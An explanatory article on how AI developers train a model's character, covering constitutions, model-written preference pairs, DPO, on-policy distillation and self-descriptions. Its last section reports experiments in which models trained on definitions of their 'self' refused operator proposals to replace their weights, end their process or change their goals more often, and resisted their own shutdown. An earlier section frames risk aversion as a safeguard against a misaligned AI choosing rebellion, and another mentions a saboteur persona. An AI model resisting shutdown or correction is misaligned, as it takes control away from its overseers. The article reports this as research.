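# Model-generated conversations for training an AI's character

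## What character means in a language model, and how it is trained

Developers of AI assistants use character training to make a language model show chosen traits, such as curiosity or candor, without being asked to. The training requires examples of these traits, often thousands of them, and language models now write most of the examples. Sometimes a stronger model writes them for a weaker one, and sometimes a model writes its own training text. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude assistants, gave the first public account of character training in 2024. Two years later, Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* described the subject as still largely unexplored in the public literature.

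### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text. The result is called a base model.

To predict text well, a language model has to predict the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story, a base model plausibly has to represent what each of them wants and knows. A base model can therefore produce many characters. Developers then teach it to play one in particular, the AI Assistant, as *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes.

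That next stage, post-training, includes several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, here mostly conversations in which the assistant answers as they would like. In preference training, each example is a preference pair, two answers to the same prompt with the better one marked, and training makes answers like the better one more likely. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people mark the better answers, developers train a second model to predict those choices, and then they train the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly.

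The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines distillation as training one model on the outputs of another, usually a larger and more powerful one. Many papers call the two "teacher" and "student". "Generating model" and "trained model" are plainer, and they also fit a model that learns from its own text. A large language model (LLM) judge is a language model that developers use to score or classify another model's text, instead of paying people to do it.

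### Trait, persona and character

A trait is a lasting tendency that has a short name and shows in many situations. Caution, for example, is a trait, and refusing to explain how to pick a lock is one of many behaviors it would produce. Knowing an assistant's traits is useful because they help predict how it will act in situations nobody has tried. Lambert counts removing openers such as "Certainly" as part of character training, but I would call these verbal habits, because they recur in many kinds of conversations without helping with that prediction.

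A persona is any character a model can produce, such as a historical figure, a villain in a story or the default assistant. Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant, which is a persona, from the network that generates its lines. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose psychology people can discuss sensibly even though he does not exist. On this view, calling an assistant candid describes the character in the conversation and does not settle what the network is like. Marks and colleagues say the view may be incomplete, because they do not know whether post-training also gives a model goals that belong to no persona.

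Character is the set of traits and values that an assistant shows by default, when nobody has told it to play a part. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* defines it similarly, as "a set of stable behavioural dispositions". How stable these dispositions are is an empirical question. *The Assistant Axis* reports that post-training steers a model toward one region of the personas available to it but only loosely tethers it there, so the model can lose its intended character over a long conversation. Researchers call this persona drift.

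### One refusal, several manners

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained small models to take on eleven personas in *Open Character Training*, the first openly published version of the method. They asked several of these models, "Where can I buy steroids?" The starting model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, replied only that it could not help. After training for a caring character, it gently suggested healthier approaches. The sarcastic version said the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and that plenty of legal supplements involve no "shady dealers". A protective version, trained to put human flourishing first, mentioned legitimate medical uses and offered information about legal alternatives.

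None of them told the user where to buy steroids. Maiya and colleagues use the example to show that character training changes an assistant's manner rather than its content. Lambert had defined it in much the same way in *Character training*, an early 2025 post in the Interconnects newsletter. That distinction is useful but too simple. Even here the content changes a little, because a user who hears about medical uses and legal alternatives learns something that a flat refusal leaves out. And one of the eleven personas is a saboteur that hides harmful advice under a helpful tone, so the problem lies entirely in the content. Lambert's later textbook widens the definition to personality, values and manner, which fits the evidence better. The steroids example supports only the narrower claim that a developer can change how an assistant refuses without changing whether it refuses.

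### System prompts, role-play and personalization

Three other ways of changing how an assistant talks look much like character training from the user's side.

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation, such as an instruction to be brief and cheerful. It changes what the model reads but not the model's weights, so its effect ends when the text is removed. Character training does change the weights, and when Maiya and colleagues tried to talk models out of their assigned characters, the trained characters held up better than the prompted ones. Character training can also use system prompts to produce its data. A common way to get examples of a trait is to describe it in one model's system prompt, collect that model's answers, and train another model on those answers without the prompt.

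Character differs from role-play on request because it appears when no one has asked the model to play a part. In Lambert's example of role-play, a user wants an email written in the voice of a burnt-out employee. The model can write it without any change in its character, just as an honest person can play a liar on stage. The sources do not support the deeper distinction that role-play is pretense while character is real. Anthropic describes a base model's assistant as pure role-play, and the trained assistant as still an enacted persona, though a more tailored one.

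*Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the research into role-playing, where the model is given a persona, and personalization, where the model adapts to its user's persona. One product can do both. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024) gives the example of a philosophy tutor that plays Socrates and also builds a profile of its student. A character trait can also resemble personalization. One persona in *Open Character Training* is a poetic assistant that adapts its verse to the user's mood. Its answers differ between users, but its disposition to attend to mood is the same for everyone and is stored in the weights, so it is part of the character.

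### How the method developed

Character training grew out of a simple prompting technique. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to make a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They began by placing fourteen written conversations, in which the assistant behaved well, before each new one. The base model predicts how a document will continue, so it wrote similar behavior for the assistant in the new conversation.

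A long prompt takes up room in every conversation, and its benefit disappears when it is removed. Askell and colleagues therefore used what they called context distillation, training the model to answer without the prompt as it would have with it. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) extended the idea to instructions and reasoning. The model first answers a question with instructions and room to reason, and is then trained to give the same final answer from the question alone. Much of today's character data is still made in a similar way. The model writes with a description of the character in its prompt, and the description is removed before training.

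The next step, in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), was to have the model correct its own answers. The researchers started with an assistant that people had trained only to be helpful, so it would help with nearly anything. When asked how to get into a neighbor's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then had the model criticize its answer using a written principle and rewrite it, and the new answer advised against getting into the wifi. They repeated this cycle up to four times for each prompt, drawing at random from 16 principles, and fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model picked the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human labels in preference training, except for helpfulness, which people still labeled.

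Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels for harm. It also almost never dodged a question. Bai and colleagues called their list of principles a constitution. One principle came close to describing a character, since it told the judging model to prefer what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested whether a single sentence, "do what's best for humanity", could replace such a list. Maiya and colleagues later based their protective persona on that sentence.

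Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) reported that the company had mostly trained earlier models to avoid harm, and that for Claude 3 it added training for traits that people admire in one another, such as open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. The training used a variant of Constitutional AI in which Claude wrote and ranked its own answers. Anthropic wrote the traits as first-person statements, including one about being willing to disagree with views that Claude thinks "unethical, extreme, or factually mistaken". It preferred broad traits to particular opinions, and it did not want Claude to treat the traits as rules.

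The word "constitution" now means any written description of the character a developer intends a model to have. The one Anthropic published in 2023 borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, as Lambert recounts in *An Introduction to Character Training*. Maiya and colleagues wrote constitutions of about ten first-person sentences each. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document, written mainly for Claude, that gives reasons. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why their makers want certain behavior in order to use good judgment in new situations. Anthropic treats the document as the final authority on Claude's character.

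Character training has also begun to move earlier, into pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) inserts short first-person reflections into the pretraining documents. A model writes these reflections, guided by a constitution.

### Why models write the data

The most obvious reason to generate training data with a model is volume. For *Constitutional AI*, crowdworkers wrote 42,496 prompts meant to bait an assistant into bad behavior, and a model that had seen some of them wrote another 140,335. The second stage used nearly a million more model-written prompts. *Constitutional AI* says that training on human feedback usually takes tens of thousands of labels or more, and a new goal can mean collecting them again. A developer using a constitution can instead edit a sentence in it and rerun the process.

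Editing a written principle also gives developers a kind of control that human labels do not. Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the assistant trained on their judgments became evasive, sometimes for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable question. This trait came from thousands of separate decisions, without anyone choosing it. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody could feasibly read and summarize that many decisions, whereas a developer can read a written principle. A developer can also commission two answers to the same question, one in character and one not, so that the trait is the most conspicuous difference between them.

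Some situations rarely come up in ordinary use. Most people want something done, and few ask an assistant what it values or press it to give up a view. Anthropic had Claude write such messages, including questions about Claude itself. Maiya and colleagues found that they needed far fewer examples when the prompts were written to be relevant to the constitution.

However, a summary from Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook, describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias, and model preferences as more consistent but more biased. As a dataset grows, random errors tend to cancel out, but bias remains because a model can repeat the same error a hundred thousand times.

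*Constitutional AI* gives an early example of what this can do. With too much training, its assistants became harsh toward users who asked about harmful things, or added the same reassurance, "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one firmly rejected the idea, then told the questioner "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

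Commissioned pairs have a similar weakness. Maiya and colleagues took the in-character answers from GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model, and the plain answers from the small model they were training, so each pair also contained other differences between the two models. Anyone who trains on such text has to check whether it shows the intended traits and what other patterns it contains.

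## Ranking answers by how well they show a trait

In the method Anthropic described in 2024, people write the traits and Claude produces everything else. Some traits describe conduct, such as telling people the truth when they would rather hear something else. Others are facts about Claude, such as that it has no body and cannot remember past conversations. Lambert quotes a podcast interview in which Amanda Askell said that a trait can be short or more detailed.

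Claude first writes messages related to a trait that a user might send. For the honesty trait, a user might share a weak poem and ask if it is ready to publish. Claude then reads the traits and writes several answers to the message, each meant to be in character. Finally, it ranks the answers by how well they fit the traits. An answer that points out the poem's forced rhymes might rank above one that buries the same criticism in praise.

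Anthropic uses the rankings to train a separate preference model, which scores answers, including ones that were never ranked. The 2024 post doesn't describe the next step, but in Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic adapted, training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

No person labels this data, but researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behavior and adjust the traits accordingly. These checks matter because the same model writes and judges the answers. If Claude confuses honesty with bluntness, it will probably write blunt answers and then rank them first, and no later step in the procedure would correct the mistake.

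In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its own values. Askell soon confirmed that the document had been used in training, according to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Lambert says Anthropic had used the document in supervised training, so ranking was not the only method. The document became the constitution of January 2026, which is more than 35,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). The credits of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) include "several Claude models". Anthropic said at the time that Claude uses the constitution to write data that helps it understand the document, relevant conversations, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers.

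Neither the 2024 post nor the 2026 announcement gives the number of messages, the number of answers to each, or the share of training that relies on rankings. Neither compares a Claude model trained with rankings to one trained without them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of Claude's character comes from ranking.

### Pairs that need no judge

Maiya and colleagues did not rank answers in the first stage of their open version. They arranged the data so that they knew in advance which answer was better.

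The humorous assistant's constitution contains about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Anthropic's 2023 constitution instead instructed a judge to choose the response that was, for example, more honest or less harmful. A statement beginning "I am" can be put directly into a model's prompt to describe the character it should play.

GLM 4.5 Air played the character. Its system prompt gave it a name, called it a new AI system, listed the traits and told it not to mention them. The name and the word "new" made GLM take on the traits more readily. GLM reasons before it answers, so the researchers also wrote the first sentence of its reasoning, which was about making the response fit its traits. GLM's answers became the chosen answers, and the rejected ones came from the model in training (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B), which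 answered the same messages without any of these instructions. The training data left out GLM's system prompt and reasoning.

The messages came from the existing LIMA dataset and from a new set aimed at the constitutions. The researchers wrote several messages for each statement by hand, and a larger Llama model extended the list. Each combination of model and persona had about six million tokens of training data. A second training stage used text that the model wrote about itself.

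### The loss on one pair

To train on these pairs, Maiya and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO needs no separate preference model. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training, called the reference, and computes a loss for each pair:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

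Here $x$ is the message, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the reference. Each logarithm, called a log-ratio, measures how far training has raised or lowered the answer's probability. The margin is the difference between the two log-ratios, multiplied by the constant $\beta$. The function $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1.

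Before training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the margin is 0. Since $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. If training raises the chosen answer's log-ratio to +4 and lowers the rejected answer's to −6, the chosen answer becomes about 55 times as likely as before and the rejected one about 1/400 as likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Maiya and colleagues used, the margin is 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1. $\sigma(1)$ is 0.731, so the loss falls to 0.313. The pair also changes the weights less, because its gradient is scaled by $1-\sigma(m)$, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.27.

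The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −2 for the chosen answer and −12 for the rejected one give the same loss of 0.313, although the chosen answer has become less likely than it was at the start. To counter this, Maiya and colleagues added a small term that directly rewards the model for giving the chosen answers a high probability. They also added a penalty for moving far from the reference model.

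Factors like 55 and 400 apply to whole answers, so the average change per token is small. In a 400-token answer, a log-ratio of +4 makes each token about 1% more likely on average. A model can reach this log-ratio by becoming much more sarcastic in a few places, or by leaning very slightly toward the other author's habits in every sentence. Both changes lower the loss equally because the formula has no term for the trait.

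### Trait or author?

This is a problem for Maiya and colleagues' design, because GLM writes all of the chosen answers and none of the rejected ones. A model could lower its loss by learning to be sarcastic, to write like GLM, or both.

When asked what it most liked to talk about with humans, the original Llama model gave a numbered list of eight topics. After the preference stage for the sarcastic persona, it answered in a short paragraph about "the usual human dramas". The printed examples for the remorseful and nonchalant personas show the same change from a numbered list to prose. It is hard to tell why the lists disappeared. Perhaps sarcastic, remorseful and nonchalant speakers all avoid them, or perhaps GLM avoided them when it played a character and Llama picked up the habit.

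Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how informative such a habit is. Take any feature that an answer either has or lacks. If it occurs in a share $p_c$ of the chosen answers and a share $p_r$ of the rejected ones, somebody who looks only at that feature can pick the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\left|p_c-p_r\right|.$$

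If 90% of GLM's answers and only 40% of Llama's had no numbered lists (invented figures), someone could pick out the chosen answer 75% of the time by checking only for lists. A larger dataset does not help when the same two models write every pair, because the gap between their habits stays the same.

Curci and colleagues also tested how this affects training, using pairs in which a larger model wrote the chosen answer and a smaller model from the same family wrote the rejected one, with no judge. OLMo2-1B, a small model, lost 0.1 points on average over four benchmarks after training on these pairs. It gained 4.8 points after training on the original dataset, in which many models had written the answers and a judge had ranked them. Using answers from more models, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models they trained. These benchmarks measure skills such as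 mathematics and following instructions, so the result applies to character only by analogy. GLM and Llama come from different companies, though, and their habits may well differ more than those of two models from one family.

An experiment in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) has a cleaner design but is further from character training. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on 8,000 multiple-choice questions. The chosen answer was always correct, and a cue in the question always pointed to it. The model still learned to rely on the cue. When tested on questions whose cue pointed to a wrong answer, the model trained with $\beta$ at 0.1 favored that answer 62% of the time, against 14% when there was no cue.

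A classifier can usually identify which persona an answer came from, so the eleven trained models do differ from one another. Author habits alone cannot explain these differences, because all eleven personas have the same pair of authors for any given starting model. Each model probably learned its own trait plus some GLM habits common to all eleven, though this is an inference.

The simplest way to separate the two influences could be to have one model write both answers, once with the constitution in its prompt and once without. A more thorough way is to have GLM and Llama each write an in-character and a plain answer to every message. In half of the pairs, GLM's in-character answer is preferred to Llama's plain one, and in the other half, Llama's in-character answer is preferred to GLM's plain one. Any habit that a model shows both in and out of character is then equally common among the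 preferred and rejected answers, so Curci and colleagues' formula gives it a chance accuracy of 50%.

Crossed pairs like these would also work as a test of existing models. A researcher could show the sarcastic model a plain answer by GLM and a sarcastic one by the original Llama, and compute which answer training had made relatively more likely. If it was usually GLM's plain answer, the model had mainly learned to write like GLM. Another useful control is a model trained on pairs of plain answers from GLM and Llama, with GLM's always marked as preferred, because nothing it learned could have come from a constitution.

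Claude writes all the answers in Anthropic's 2024 procedure, which avoids the problem of two authors. The ranking then has to identify which answers best show the trait, but rankings have weaknesses too. Curci and colleagues cite research in which length, formatting and similarity to the judge's own writing influenced the verdicts of LLM judges.

### Grading the model's own words

On-policy distillation needs neither the second author nor the ranking. "On-policy" means that the model learns from text it has just written. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used it as follows. The model answers a message with no system prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, with the constitution in its prompt, then computes how likely it would have been to write each token of the answer at that point.

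If the model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the copy gives it 0.4, training makes the token more likely in that context. If the copy gives it only 0.02, training makes it less likely. The strength of each adjustment is the difference between the two log-probabilities, which is 0.69 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. Averaged over many answers, these differences estimate the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the two versions differ, which is zero only when their probabilities match.

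In this setup, the model and its graders are the same network, except for a small set of added weights called an adapter. Training adjusts the adapter, and the researchers switch it off when the copy does the grading, so the model can learn nothing from the copy except the text in the prompt. Every token also gets its own grade, whereas a preference pair gives one verdict on two whole answers. However, the copy can grade only what the model writes, so training doesn't encourage kinds of answers that the model never tries.

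### Twelve descriptions of a cautious agent

Dhoot and colleagues wanted to train an AI to dislike risk, because this might make it less dangerous if it were badly aligned. A badly aligned AI might have to choose between rebelling, with a small chance of gaining a lot, and cooperating for a modest but reliable payment. Thornley and MacAskill had argued that an AI that dislikes risk would take the payment, so people could afford to make a deal with it.

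The target was a specific degree of caution. The agent should value a change of $x$ dollars in its own resources at $u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$, which makes each extra dollar matter less than the one before. A coin flip for $100 or nothing is worth about $38 to such an agent, so it would take a guaranteed $40 over the coin flip, but give up a guaranteed $5 for a 75% chance of $600.

All twelve constitutions described this character with the same eight core statements. Six phrased them as declarations, such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". The other six phrased them as routines that began "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". Within each group, the researchers varied how many worked gambles a constitution included (none, two or four) and whether it listed points along the utility curve.

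They trained two Qwen models and two Gemma models on 960 open-ended situations, such as whether to accept a 20% raise in a less secure job. The main test instead used menus of gambles with stated odds, a format that none of the training situations had. The table shows how often the models chose the option the target agent would choose, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. Each of the last three columns averages over several constitutions.

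| Model | Before training | Trained, procedural | Trained, declarative | Untrained, constitution in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 47% | 51% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 30% | 34% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 74% | 80% | 86% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 57% | 80% | 87% |

Declarative wording did better than procedural wording on all four models, by 23 points on the largest. Both wordings worked about equally well in a prompt, so wording affects what a model retains after training but hardly affects whether it can follow the text. On separate yes-or-no questions about attitudes to risk, Qwen3.8-27B gave the risk-averse answer 95% of the time after declarative training and 66% after procedural training. Dhoot and colleagues suggest that a model learns what sort of character it is from "I am risk-averse", while a routine applies only to the situation it names. This explanation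 fits the results, but they did not test it against others, and they trained each model only once per constitution.

Worked examples mostly did not help. On Gemma-4-31B, the average was 77% with no examples, 61% with two, and 68% with four. Listing points on the curve helped some models and hurt others.

The amount of training mattered more than most of these choices. With its best constitution, Gemma-4-31B reached only 21% after training on two million tokens of its own answers, 31% after four million, 74% after eight million, and 91% by the end. A researcher who stopped at two million would have concluded that the method barely works on Gemma. Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, peaked after one or two million tokens and then declined slightly.

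Dhoot and colleagues conclude that Gemma takes on a character much more readily than Qwen. The table supports this for menus of gambles, but Qwen did better in the other formats, which hid the choice inside a larger piece of work, had the model act through a software tool, gave the odds in words, or asked it to divide a budget. The best Qwen models matched the target in 90% and 95% of these cases, and the best Gemma models in 77% and 75%. Only the menu test began with instructions to think briefly and not explain any calculations. This may have held back the trained Qwen models, which tended to calculate at length when they could, although untrained Qwen models with the constitution in their prompt did well on the same menus.

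Gemma-4-31B learned to be cautious, but more so than the target agent. Its best version put nothing into the gamble in any of the budget questions, and it turned down every bet in a set where the target agent would accept them all. Its constitution included the words "I am risk-averse, not timid", and the untrained model accepted all of those bets when given the same constitution in its prompt.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with DPO on 600 pairs of worked answers to gambles. Each pair had one answer with the target agent's reasoning and one with the reasoning of an agent indifferent to risk. Three of the models hardly changed on the menus. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 19% to 43%, more than any of the twelve constitutions achieved on that model. The DPO dataset was small and its questions had the same format as the test, so these results do not show which method teaches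 a trait better.

All four models became more likely to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later, which nobody had intended. Averaged over the twelve constitutions, the rate rose from 33% to 72% on Qwen3.8-27B, from 55% to 68% on Qwen3.5-9B, from 25% to 43% on Gemma-4-12B and from 7% to 26% on Gemma-4-31B. A dislike of risk could plausibly explain this, since a delayed reward may never arrive. However, Dhoot and colleagues also trained each model on an unrelated persona, the caretaker of a small-town mineral collection, whose constitution did not mention risk or money. That training produced about half the increase on the two Qwen models, so part of their shift seems to come from the training procedure itself. It produced little or no increase on the Gemma models.

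## Self-descriptions and conversations a model has with itself

After the preference stage, Maiya and colleagues had each model write biographies, letters and diary entries about itself and talk with a copy of itself, then trained it on the resulting text. They call this material introspective data, meaning text where a model describes or enacts its own character, usually without a user present.

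Despite its name, the method does not require the model to look inward and report what it finds. One prompt asks for a letter to "an old version of yourself", and another for a "personal backstory (lore)". A model has no memories of its training, so it has to invent most of what it writes. The result can still be useful training data if the assistant it describes has the intended character.

### Can models describe themselves accurately?

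MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* defines introspection much more strictly. Under its definition, a model's account of itself must match the model's behavior or inner workings, depend causally on them, and draw on access that an outsider lacks.

Models are mostly poor at predicting their own behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared what 12 models predicted about themselves with what they did in nine behavioral evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, separately for each academic subject. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject. Across all the evaluations, the models' predictions barely correlated with their behavior (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions. But predictions about "capable AI agents in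 general" did about as well (0.28), so the models seem to have been using general knowledge of AI assistants.

Training a model on self-descriptions can make them more accurate, but it also changes the behavior they describe. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behavior. The models got better at predicting that particular behavior, but the behavior also shifted, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. A trained model's explanations often fitted its own current behavior better than the behavior they were meant to explain. This happened only when the explanations used in training stayed close enough to the trained model's own behavior.

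Character training is meant to change the model's behavior, so the model's description of itself need not be true when the model writes it, as long as it becomes true afterwards. The same change during training would be a nuisance for a developer who is trying to measure the model.

### Ten prompts and 2,000 conversations

For the self-descriptions, Maiya and colleagues used each model after the preference stage. They put its constitution back into the system prompt and added that the model was "in a reflective mood today". Each model then answered ten prompts 1,000 times each. Besides the letter and the backstory, it wrote a Wikipedia-style biography, a diary entry for future versions to recall, and thoughts on its drives, its legacy and future AI systems. The researchers removed the system prompt before training.

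A constitution of ten sentences leaves out most of a character, and the researchers hoped that a model would fill in the rest when it wrote a long biography. The nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", listed eight guiding principles, and described how users supposedly felt about it. Much of this restated the constitution, but in a form that would rarely appear in answers to ordinary questions. Two earlier findings encouraged the researchers. Training on documents implying that AI assistants hold certain beliefs had changed the beliefs that models expressed. Models had also picked up traits from seemingly irrelevant text written by a closely related model, an effect called subliminal learning.

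The same model wrote both sides of each self-conversation. Before each turn, the software swapped the labels "user" and "assistant", so the model always wrote as the assistant and read its copy's last message as coming from the user. Both sides had the same constitution, a list of traits, in their prompt. In half of the 2,000 conversations, the prompt also included a line giving the copies freedom to pursue whatever they wanted. In the other half, the added line was an invitation to reflect on themselves. The training data kept a short system prompt identifying the user as an identical AI system, but omitted the constitution.

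Each conversation had ten turns. Shorter conversations often lacked the creativity the researchers wanted, and longer ones were more likely to become too esoteric to follow.

A thousand biographies of one assistant tend to resemble each other, and a model trained on its own repetitive text can start to write more and more narrowly, a problem called model collapse. Maiya and colleagues found that the prose in the model's conversations with itself was far more varied, and reported that including these conversations in training led to better writing. The conversations probably vary more because each turn responds to the one before, so a small early difference can lead two conversations to quite different subjects. In one, two copies of the sarcastic model analyzed watching paint dry in great detail.

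The 12,000 transcripts came to about eight million tokens for each model and persona. The models went through them once, in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

### What the second stage added

To test the effect, Maiya and colleagues had the original model, before any character training, answer a user's first message. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and a trained model answered. This is harder for the trained model than starting a new conversation, because the conversation already contains an answer in the voice of a standard assistant. A classifier then guessed which of the eleven personas had written the second answer. Its F1 score combines the share of a persona's answers it finds with how often it is right when it names that persona. A classifier that makes no mistakes scores 1.

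In a separate test on 500 ordinary prompts, GLM 4.5 Air judged which of two answers was more coherent while fitting the intended traits. The researchers kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers.

| Model | F1 score, preference stage only | F1 score, both stages | Coherence: both stages beat preference stage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 77.0% |
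| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 75.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 87.9% |

These gains are large, but self-description may not have produced them. The preference data consisted of single answers, so the self-conversations were these personas' first multi-turn training, and the classifier test measured whether they stayed in character on a second turn. Multi-turn practice cannot be the whole explanation, because the second stage also helped when a single message told the model to stop role-playing. But the models with both stages also had more training overall, on text written with the constitution in the prompt, and eight million tokens of ordinary in-character answers might have produced equally large gains.

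Maiya and colleagues did not vary the amount, diversity or source of the introspective data, and say that doing so might show how the data works. They also did not report separate results for self-descriptions and self-conversations.

A higher classifier score means a persona is easier to recognize, which does not always make the assistant better. When a user asked about calling the police over a barking dog, the nonchalant Llama with only the preference stage suggested animal control or the landlord. With both stages, it mostly advised not worrying and ended with "Just roll with it!" The remorseful version with both stages apologized at greater length before and after naming its dinner guests. The humorous version's haiku are a clearer success. The original model wrote about snow and moonlight, and after the preference stage it still wrote about snowflakes. After the second stage, its haiku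 began "My thoughts are popcorn".

### Why a description might change behavior

The case for expecting self-descriptions to create a character has four steps:

1. To predict what a speaker will write, a model represents what that speaker is like.
2. When thousands of self-descriptions agree, it is easier to predict them by representing one character who would write them all than by learning each text separately.
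3. The model uses the same representation when it describes the assistant and when it acts as the assistant.
4. Training on the descriptions therefore changes how the assistant acts.

Alternatively, the model may only learn to recite a self-description. For example, it might learn to write that it cares about telling people hard truths whenever someone asks who it is, but still praise every business plan it sees. Its biographies would look perfect, and it would pass any test made up of questions about its character. The problem would be visible only in how it behaved in other conversations.

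The first step is fairly safe, for the reasons Marks and colleagues gave with the story of Linda. Whether the second is safe depends on the data. A model may easily learn ten thousand answers to ten prompts as ten essays with minor variations, which is another reason to want the more varied conversations.

The weakest assumption is that description and conduct share a representation. If they shared one fully, Blandfort and Pawar should have found a correlation well above 0.04. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found a milder gap using 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Models were better at picking the option that fitted a named value than at picking it after being told to hold that value. Gemini's accuracy dropped the most, by 3.9% on average. This suggests that a model can know what a value requires without acting on it, but that the two usually go together.

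Dhoot and colleagues found that "I am risk-averse" worked better than a written routine. That finding is of limited use here because they trained their models on answers to everyday decisions, not on the models' descriptions of themselves.

### Five meanings of "I"

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained models only on self-descriptions. They wrote five definitions of what a model means by "I": its weights, the process currently running, its whole family of past and future versions, its goal, or its preferences. For each definition, they also specified when two things count as the same self, which changes the self survives, and when it ends. If the self is the weights, for example, it ends when no copy of them exists anywhere.

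Hao and Ho wrote 100 questions on these topics, and Claude Opus 5 paraphrased each one 11 times. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all 1,200 questions under each self-conception, in one-turn dialogues. Opus 5 then checked that no dialogue stated or implied a preference, desire, intention, action or value judgment, or claimed that the model was conscious. Hao and Ho fine-tuned five open models on each set of dialogues, making 25 trained versions.

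In the main test, an operator proposed to end one of these things and left the decision to the model. One proposal was to replace the weights and delete every copy of the old ones, and another was to change the goal. The alternatives met the team's requirements equally well. The table shows how often the models refused, averaged over the five models from the individual results in the paper's appendix.

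| What the proposal would end | Untrained models | Models trained to identify with it | Models trained on the other four definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Hao and Ho report that refusals rose by 45, 52, 27, 8 and 24 points over the untrained models, in the order of the table, but their appendix does not support this. Those figures are close to the gaps between the last two columns, which are both for trained models. Compared with the untrained models, refusals rose clearly for weights, running process and model family, but not for goal or preferences.

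Part of the reason is that untrained models already refused almost every change to their preferences. Another is that one of these models, gpt-oss-120b, usually declined to decide, so its starting rates are based on only a few answers. Excluding it raises the untrained models' rate of refusing to change the goal from 64% to 79%, while their rate for preferences stays at 98%.

The training did not make the models more protective in general. In 14 of the 20 combinations of a trained version and something it did not identify with, the model refused less often than it did without the training. When the models chose what to carry over to a second deployment, those that identified with their weights ranked the weights first 90% of the time, up from 5%.

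Other scenarios involved copies. Untrained models almost never said that an identical deployment was "me". After training, models that identified with their weights, goal or preferences said so 70% to 83% of the time, and those that identified with their running process never did. These answers come close to reciting the definitions, which say what counts as the same self. But models that identified with their weights also applied the idea to decisions about shutdown, approving their own 74% of the time if an identical deployment would take over and 18% of the time if an unrelated model would. Untrained models approved it 47% and 58% of the time, respectively.

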